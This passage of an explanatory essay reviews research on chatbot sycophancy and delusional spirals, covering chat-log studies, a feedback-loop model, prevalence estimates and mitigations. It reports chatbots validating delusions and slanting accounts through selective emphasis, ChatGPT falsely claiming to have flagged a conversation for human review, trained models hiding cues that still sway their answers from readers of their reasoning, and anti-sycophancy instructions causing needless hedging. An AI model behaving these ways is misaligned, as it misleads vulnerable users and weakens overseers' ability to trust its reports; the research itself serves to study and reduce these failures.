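Researchers need records of real conversations to see what happens over months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages for 28 behaviours, including reflective summaries. On average, it found these summaries in 36.3% of the chatbot's messages to each person.

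That figure is uncertain because when human raters checked this label, they agreed with it on only three of the nine messages that the labelling model had marked as summaries. If the same proportion held for all the messages marked as summaries, the true share would be about 12%, but nine messages are too few for a reliable correction.

The definition also excludes summaries that add something new, so it probably wouldn't count "That fits the pattern you describe" in the project review. The researchers noticed that chatbots often rephrased and extended what users said, but they didn't label this combination separately. In one conversation, a user recalled discussing whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot offered to explore the idea and called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

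Even to restate plainly what a user said, a model has to select and order the remarks, and it may fill gaps to connect them. For example, when one user described a magnetic energy system, the chatbot replied that the user had "essentially outlined a system" for storing magnetic energy in a stable plasma arc. By saying "essentially", the chatbot ignored the difference between an idea and a working design.

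A chatbot can restate a user's idea in a tidier form, add a step, and attribute all of it to the user. If the user carries on without objecting, the conversation continues as if they had agreed to the added step, and they may later remember it as their own. In such an exchange, the chatbot both echoes the user and changes what they believe.

Some of the logs are hard to explain as echoing alone. One user came to believe they had invented a way of seeing into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another challenged the chatbot's claims about sentience with articles and accounts from people they knew, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence. Other cases fit the echoing explanation better. One user discussed their mental health problems and supplied a large amount of text about AI consciousness, and another reported earlier psychiatric diagnoses. But someone who was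 vulnerable before the conversation can still be affected by it.

### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues looked for the feedback loop in essentially the same logs, with 390,447 messages from 19 people. Their data recorded only whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Users did so in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs.

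A delusional message can influence what either party writes later, which gives four paths. The chatbot can reinforce the user's belief, the user can lead the chatbot to mirror it, and each can be influenced by their own earlier messages. With H for the human and C for the chatbot, the model is

log-odds that the user's message is delusional = α_H + β_CH z_CH + β_HH z_HH,

log-odds that the chatbot's message is delusional = α_C + β_HC z_HC + β_CC z_CC.

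The first letter in each pair is the source of the influence and the second is the party it affects. Each α is a starting level, each z is the influence that has built up along a path, and each β is how strongly that influence counts. At every turn of the party affected, z changes according to

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u),

where u is the number of delusional messages from the source since that party's last turn. On a path from a speaker to itself, u is 1 if its previous message was delusional and 0 if not. The decay rate λ determines the half-life, ln 2/λ, which is the number of turns it takes for half the influence to fade. Every z starts again from zero in a new conversation.

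In the table, the strengths, half-lives and averages are the researchers' estimates. The other two columns follow from the formula, and all effects are in log-odds.

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect of one message on the next turn | Limit if every message is delusional | Average effect in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
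| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

The chatbot's influence on itself shows how the effects add up. Its decay rate is 0.27, so 76% of the influence remains after each turn. The formula applies this decay before a message has had any effect, so a delusional reply adds 1.25 × 0.76 = 0.95 to the log-odds for the next reply. It adds 1.25 × 0.76² = 0.72 to the one after that, then 0.55, and so on. If every reply is delusional, these effects form a geometric series,

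1.25 × (0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + …) = 1.25 × 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 4.0.

The total is 2.2 after three delusional replies and 3.7 after ten, so most of the build-up happens early.

For a typical participant, the log-odds of a delusional reply from the chatbot start at −2.57, a probability of 7%. One delusional message from the user raises this to about 21%, but the effect has nearly gone three turns later. If the chatbot has already written a long run of delusional replies, they add 4.0 to the log-odds, which gives a probability of about 80% even if the user's recent messages contain no delusion. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user sets it in motion.

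The chatbot affects the user less than the user affects the chatbot, but its effect lasts longer. If all of a user's messages so far were delusional, that history alone would give the next one about a 50% chance of being delusional too. If the chatbot had also endorsed the delusion every time, the chance would rise to just over 70%.

Most messages in the logs weren't delusional, so the average effects are well below these limits. Even so, the chatbot's influence on itself multiplied the odds of a delusional message by more than seven in about a quarter of its messages. The user's influence on themselves had an effect that large in about 3% of theirs.

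### Prediction and cause

To compare the two accounts, Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. If chatbots only echo users, this path should be unnecessary. But the model fitted the data worse without it, with a log-likelihood lower by 1,494, which is far too large a difference to be chance. Still, the path improves the prediction of any one message very little. Across about 181,000 user messages, including it made the observed labels only about 0.8% more probable on average.

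This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, meaning that one series of events helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. It doesn't prove that one causes the other. If a conversation turns to a user's theory of physics, for example, the user and the chatbot may both write more delusional messages for a while. The chatbot's delusional message will then often come before the user's next one, even if it didn't influence what the user wrote.

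Labelling errors could also make an echo look like an influence. Compared with the majority of human raters, the labelling model missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages, and about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were not. If the labelling model misses a user's steady belief in one message, it may still correctly label the chatbot's echo of that message. The echo would then help predict the user's next message only because it is a second measurement of the same belief. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have affected the label on the user's next message.

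The same problems affect the estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself. If a conversation stays on one subject for 20 turns, the chatbot could give a long run of delusional replies without any of them causing the next. Experiments that replace a model's earlier replies are better evidence of this influence, and they found a much smaller effect on average.

The 19 people are also not typical users. They or their families came forward because of the harm, and many belonged to a support group. Someone who discussed a similar idea with a chatbot and then lost interest would probably never have donated their logs, so we can't use the study to estimate how often such a loop begins. The study also didn't model the effect of replies that challenge a delusion, so we can't tell from it whether these people would have done better with a chatbot that argued with them.

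The experiments show that a chatbot's replies can change what people believe, but only over a few minutes. The logs cover months, though they can't establish what caused a change in belief. Together they are good evidence that chatbots sometimes do more than echo their users, but they don't show how much of any particular delusion is due to the chatbot.

They leave even more unanswered about the team leader's case, because a suspicion about a manager is too plausible to count as a delusion. The number-rule experiment and the political conversations are closer to his case, since choosing which facts to present can mislead someone without any implausible claim. But neither study followed people long enough to show whether a passing suspicion becomes a settled belief.

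### How common distortion is

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. After a screening step, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation for several risks. One was "reality distortion potential", the risk that the conversation could leave the user with inaccurate beliefs. Anthropic, which led the study, gives these rates:

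| Level | What the model does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Agrees too readily, or leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | 1 in 60 conversations |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief, leaves a misperception unchallenged or gives biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |

All three levels together make up about 2% of conversations. The project review would probably count as mild or moderate. If there were 100 million conversations a day, even the severe rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases.

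The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying "you've opened my eyes" or acting on a false belief. They found these in 0.048% of all conversations, about a tenth of those rated moderate or severe. They consider this a lower bound, because people may change their minds or act on their new beliefs without telling the chatbot.

The details closely resemble the project review. Among conversations rated moderate or severe, the distortion most often came from validating what the user already believed, and rarely from outright fabrication. The most common subject was what another person thinks or feels. In most of the groups of similar conversations the researchers examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, with users seeking confirmation and then building on it. Users rarely tested the belief against other evidence.

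These patterns are consistent with a feedback loop, but a person whose belief was growing anyway would also keep coming back for confirmation. Anthropic emphasises that users played an active part, asking for these judgements and usually accepting them with little resistance.

The rates are hard to apply to quiet drift. The rater had only the conversation, so it couldn't detect what the user had left out or compare the account with any records. In the project review, it would have found true statements and a fairly plausible conclusion. The study may therefore miss many skewed pictures. It may also count some conversations in which the user was right, because a partner the model calls manipulative may really be manipulative.

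The rates also depend on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% in software development. The rates depend on the model too. About 60% of the sampled conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has released several newer models since. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people rated.

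Those ratings also show why users' complaints are a poor guide to distorted beliefs. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who sent a message the model had drafted and then regretted it gave below-average ratings. But users who adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still rated their conversations favourably, as one would expect if they still believed it.

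## What reduces the drift

People seldom complain about a reply that confirms what they already think, so a remedy has to work even when they don't notice a problem. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, making the chatbot truthful and warning its users both lowered the risk, but neither removed it, The Decoder reports. Researchers have tried changing how users word their messages, what the model reads and how developers train it.

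### Asking instead of telling

The easiest remedy is for the user to ask a question rather than state a belief. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute) compared yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine with statements of the same claims. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when replying to the questions, but scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale when replying to the statements. Statements beginning "I believe" drew more sycophancy than plain claims, and "I am convinced" drew the most.

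Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a question contains no opinion for the reply to endorse. The more useful finding is that a model can do the rewording. Either a separate model or the answering model first turned the user's statement into a question. Both methods reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the separate model worked best. The topics had no clear right answer, so these tests were closer to the project review than most are. But each test was a single reply to an invented message, so we can't tell whether the benefit would last six rounds.

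Rewording also leaves the user's focus unchanged. "I sometimes wonder if he wanted it to fail" becomes "Did he want it to fail?", which is less leading but still about the manager. The team leader would do better to ask what could explain the failure, and what he would expect to find in the records under each explanation. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues gave models a similar instruction, which was to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate" and to point out missing evidence and "stronger alternative interpretations".

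Having the model list its assumptions can backfire. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models rate a user on nine scales, such as how much the user wanted validation and how likely the user was to be right. Writing down these ratings before replying could make models more sycophantic than replying directly. The higher a model rated the user's chance of being right, the more it tended to accept the user's framing (a correlation of 0.47). Perhaps the model builds its reply on the written assumptions, as it does on the rest of the context. Aquilina and colleagues likewise found that an assessment helped only when the model also wrote itself advice on how to respond.

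The researchers had more success changing the assumptions inside two Llama models. For each assumption they found a direction v in the model's activations h, and shifted the activations along it while the model wrote:

h_steered = h + αv,

where a negative α weakens the assumption. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made replies less validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made the models less likely to accept the user's framing, but only slightly. That is a disappointing result for the project review, where the framing was the problem. All of these are also assumptions about the user, whereas the team leader's unmarked assumption was about somebody else.

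### The final summary, rewritten

The model could have marked the assumption and restored the alternatives in round six of the project review by writing this under "Why the project failed": "A data interface that arrived seven weeks late, the decision in February to add a second warehouse, and the transfer of one of our five developers in March may have contributed. We have not established how much each mattered or yet asked the manager for his account."

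This version is hardly longer than the original, but it restores the figure for the supplier's delay and applies "may have contributed" to all three causes. The suspicion about the manager's motive doesn't belong in a company document. The model could tell the team leader separately that it left this out because nothing he had described showed what the manager wanted.

The rewrite also drops the missed meetings and the cost forecast, which arguably tilts the account the other way. Those facts came up only in answer to the model's question about what else the manager did. A similar question about the supplier might have reminded the team leader of two more late deliveries. Rewording the last reply can't supply this missing information, so the model's questions would have to cover all three causes before it leaves any facts out.

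### A clean start and a second reader

If the model's earlier replies are carrying the suspicion forward, removing them should help. In Shnaidman's tests, deleting the earlier conversation worked far better than telling the model to disregard it. A user can do the same by opening a new conversation and pasting in the facts. The team leader would have to paste his own notes rather than the model's draft, which already puts the manager first. Even his notes would be one-sided, for the reason just given.

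Deleting all of a model's earlier replies can also remove work it still needs, so Li and colleagues recommend managing those replies selectively. Developers can also train a model to rely less on them. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) trained a model to answer a long exchange as it would if the user had given all the information in one message. The training used only mathematics, but the model also improved on other kinds of task. Both this training and similar training by Chen and colleagues aim to have the model keep the user's information and discard its own early guesses.

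Another possibility is to give the evidence to a reader who doesn't know what the user thinks. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner or leave them to soak overnight. The model always read both positions in full, but the user called a different one "my" opinion in each version, as in a paired-framing test. When the model could send the question to a copy of itself without revealing which position was the user's, its decisions matched those of a model that had never been told.

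That is a better result than most instructions achieve. The disputes resemble the team leader's, except that in them both sides had stated their case. A second reader of the project review would see three complaints about the manager and could notice that his account was missing, but couldn't supply it.

### What memory systems keep

An old conversation can still influence a new one if a memory feature brings back notes from it. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems with five models. A simulated user discussed a misconception with a chatbot for about eight turns. Later, a model answered a multiple-choice question on the subject, with either that conversation or a memory system's notes on it as context. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it got right with no context.

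In one example, the user says that a knee normally bends no further than 115 degrees, and the chatbot calls this a sensible maximum. The memory system stores the user's belief, and the model later gives 115 degrees as the normal limit instead of 135.

On moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's answer in 1.6% of cases after reading the whole conversation, but in 40.2% after reading notes extracted from it by Mem0, one of the three systems. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 6.1% to 10.2%. The researchers blame the short notes these systems extract, which keep the user's belief but leave out what the chatbot said against it.

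They then tried three fixes for Mem0, using GPT-5.2. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations.

| What the model read | Switched to the user's answer, moral dilemmas | Switched, science and medicine | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's notes | 41.0% | 7.8% | 73.6% |
| The notes, with a warning that they may record mere opinions | 26.5% | 5.8% | 72.6% |
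| Notes that also cover the chatbot's replies | 20.3% | 5.6% | 75.2% |
| A prose summary that keeps track of who said what | 12.8% | 4.7% | 75.7% |
| The whole conversation | 6.1% | 4.9% | not tested |

The summary was about the same length as the notes, so extra detail doesn't explain its advantage. Filtering looked less promising, because small classifiers trained to predict when a model with memory would abandon a right answer were mostly inaccurate, even when given the notes.

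Keeping the chatbot's replies helps only if those replies were sound. When the researchers had the chatbot support the user's misconception, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 15.5% of moral dilemmas even when it could read the whole conversation, compared with 5.3% when the chatbot had been critical. The project review is more like the supportive case, and a memory system that stored the chatbot's replies would store the word "pattern". The largest reduction came when the user accepted the chatbot's criticism before the conversation ended, which lowered the rate with Mem0's notes from 42.1% to 6.9%.

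### Training against the tilt

Consistency training directly targets a model's tendency to agree with the user. A developer adds a hint of what the user would like to hear to a question, then trains the model to respond as it did without the hint. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One trained the model to write the same words with and without the hint, and the other trained its internal activations to match. Both reduced sycophancy about equally, with little or no loss on a test of general knowledge. The smallest model resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 49% of questions before its activations were trained to match, and on 64% afterward.

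The training may not carry over to conversation. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B to resist one kind of misleading cue, then tested them on that cue and five others. Only one of the six cues involved more than one turn, and the word-matching method made the GPT model more likely to follow that cue. Both models also learned to stop mentioning cues that still affected their answers, so anyone reading their reasoning would have had less warning of the influence.

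Imran and colleagues propose rewarding the model according to how often it follows the cue, and leaving its wording free. Each reply earns

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p),

where p is the share of replies that give the suggested answer when the cue is there, p_ref is the share that give it without the cue, and T is 1 if this reply gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the shares are 40% and 5%. A reply that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that resists it earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. On the five cues they hadn't trained on, this reduced cue-following on average in both models, and neither became significantly less likely to mention any of them.

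The method doesn't need a version of the question without the cue. This matters for the project review, where the user's suspicion affects the whole account and would be hard to remove. A developer could instead write pairs of conversations, one with a user who suspects the manager and one with a user who suspects the supplier, and reward the model for putting the manager first equally often in both. This would use the paired-framing test for training, and would penalise a slanted selection of facts even if every sentence were true. But requiring identical rates would go too far. In the café example, the owner's hunch justified part of the difference between the two answers, and strict matching would remove that part along with the distortion.

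### Written rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis or technically true statements. The summary in round six fits that description well. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, has faithfulness to human intent as its foundation and includes honesty and transparency among its other values. Faithfulness to intent doesn't settle the team leader's case, because he wanted a review his company could rely on and probably also one that agreed with him.

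These documents state what the developers want, and a model can fall short of them without any single reply looking like a breach. Comparisons between models are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the rules. UK AISI found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggested that newer models may have benefited from training aimed at the problem. But the three models differ in their rules, training data and abilities, and all came out before OpenAI's October revision.

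### Watching the conversation as it runs

Mid-conversation corrections wore off in Luthra's tests, reminders have had mixed effects, and only some models acknowledge earlier errors without prompting. One alternative is to keep measuring the conversation and adjust the replies as it changes.

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, scored messages from 0 to 1 for how closely they resembled posts from online forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. They built simulated users from the posting histories of real Reddit members and had them talk to GPT-5 and two small open models for 34 turns. The score rose over the conversation for users based on members of those forums, but stayed level or fell for the others. The increase was substantially smaller when the chatbot's replies were adjusted to the user's current score.

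Each user was a language model imitating five old posts, so the result concerns the wording of simulated messages, not anyone's beliefs. The score would also be little use to the team leader. "I sometimes wonder if he wanted it to fail" doesn't read like a post about hallucinations, so a system triggered by that kind of language would never step in. He would need a different score, such as how many of the model's last few replies favoured one explanation.

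Detecting a problem doesn't help if nobody acts on it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of the conversations in which ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages in these transcripts. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT replied that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who at first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him instead of addressing his report.

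Adler proposes that companies give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features, test regularly whether it describes them honestly, and staff their support teams to handle such reports. These measures would give a user who has begun to doubt the conversation a way to get help outside it, which matters because a chatbot that has misled someone is unreliable when it says help is coming. They would not stop a chatbot from favouring one explanation over another.

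### The price of overcorrecting

A model that resists its user will sometimes reject a valid correction. Preliminary experiments on open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggest that reducing a user's influence can also stop a model from learning from what the user tells it. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that this depends on how much the model can write. When replies were cut short, giving in to a wrong objection and accepting a right one behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppressed the other. When the model had room to reason, they no longer behaved like a single tendency, and self-correction became the larger effect.

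An instruction that makes a model look less sycophantic can also make it less accurate. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the user objects to every answer. The model abandons 5% of its right answers, losing 4, and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, gaining 6, so it ends up with 82 right answers. An instruction that halved both rates would leave it with 81.

Caveats can also make answers less useful. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added an anti-sycophancy instruction to questions in which the user stated a false belief. The instruction reduced switches from right to wrong answers by up to 6.5 percentage points in some settings. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without reasoning first, it also made them express uncertainty on about a fifth of the questions they had answered correctly without it, despite the user's false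 belief. A team leader who asks when the supplier delivered and is told that this is hard to know may miss an answer the model could have given. The rewritten summary avoids this because it marks as uncertain only what nobody has established.

Fresh conversations and bare memories lose continuity. When the simulated user had been right about a science or medical question and GPT-5.2 had at first been wrong, Mem0's notes led it to the right answer 38% of the time. Turning the memory off would have removed that help along with the harm. Users may also not want to explain a project again every few days, and may leave out facts that seem unimportant.

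A less sycophantic chatbot may also seem cold. People trusted the sycophantic model more in experiments by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, so a company that makes its chatbot blunter risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't. But a study of models' assumptions found that people want comfort from a chatbot less often than models assume. When a question hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94% of answers about a human listener said the asker wanted emotional support or reassurance, compared with 58%, still a majority, when people imagined asking an AI.

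Clinical guidance on psychosis, which Aquilina and colleagues cite, recommends acknowledging a person's distress without endorsing the belief or bluntly confronting it. This suggests a way for a model to avoid both agreement and coldness. The team leader's case is far milder, but the same approach would work. A reply can acknowledge that losing a developer in the middle of a late project must have been frustrating, and still include a question about what the manager needed that developer for.
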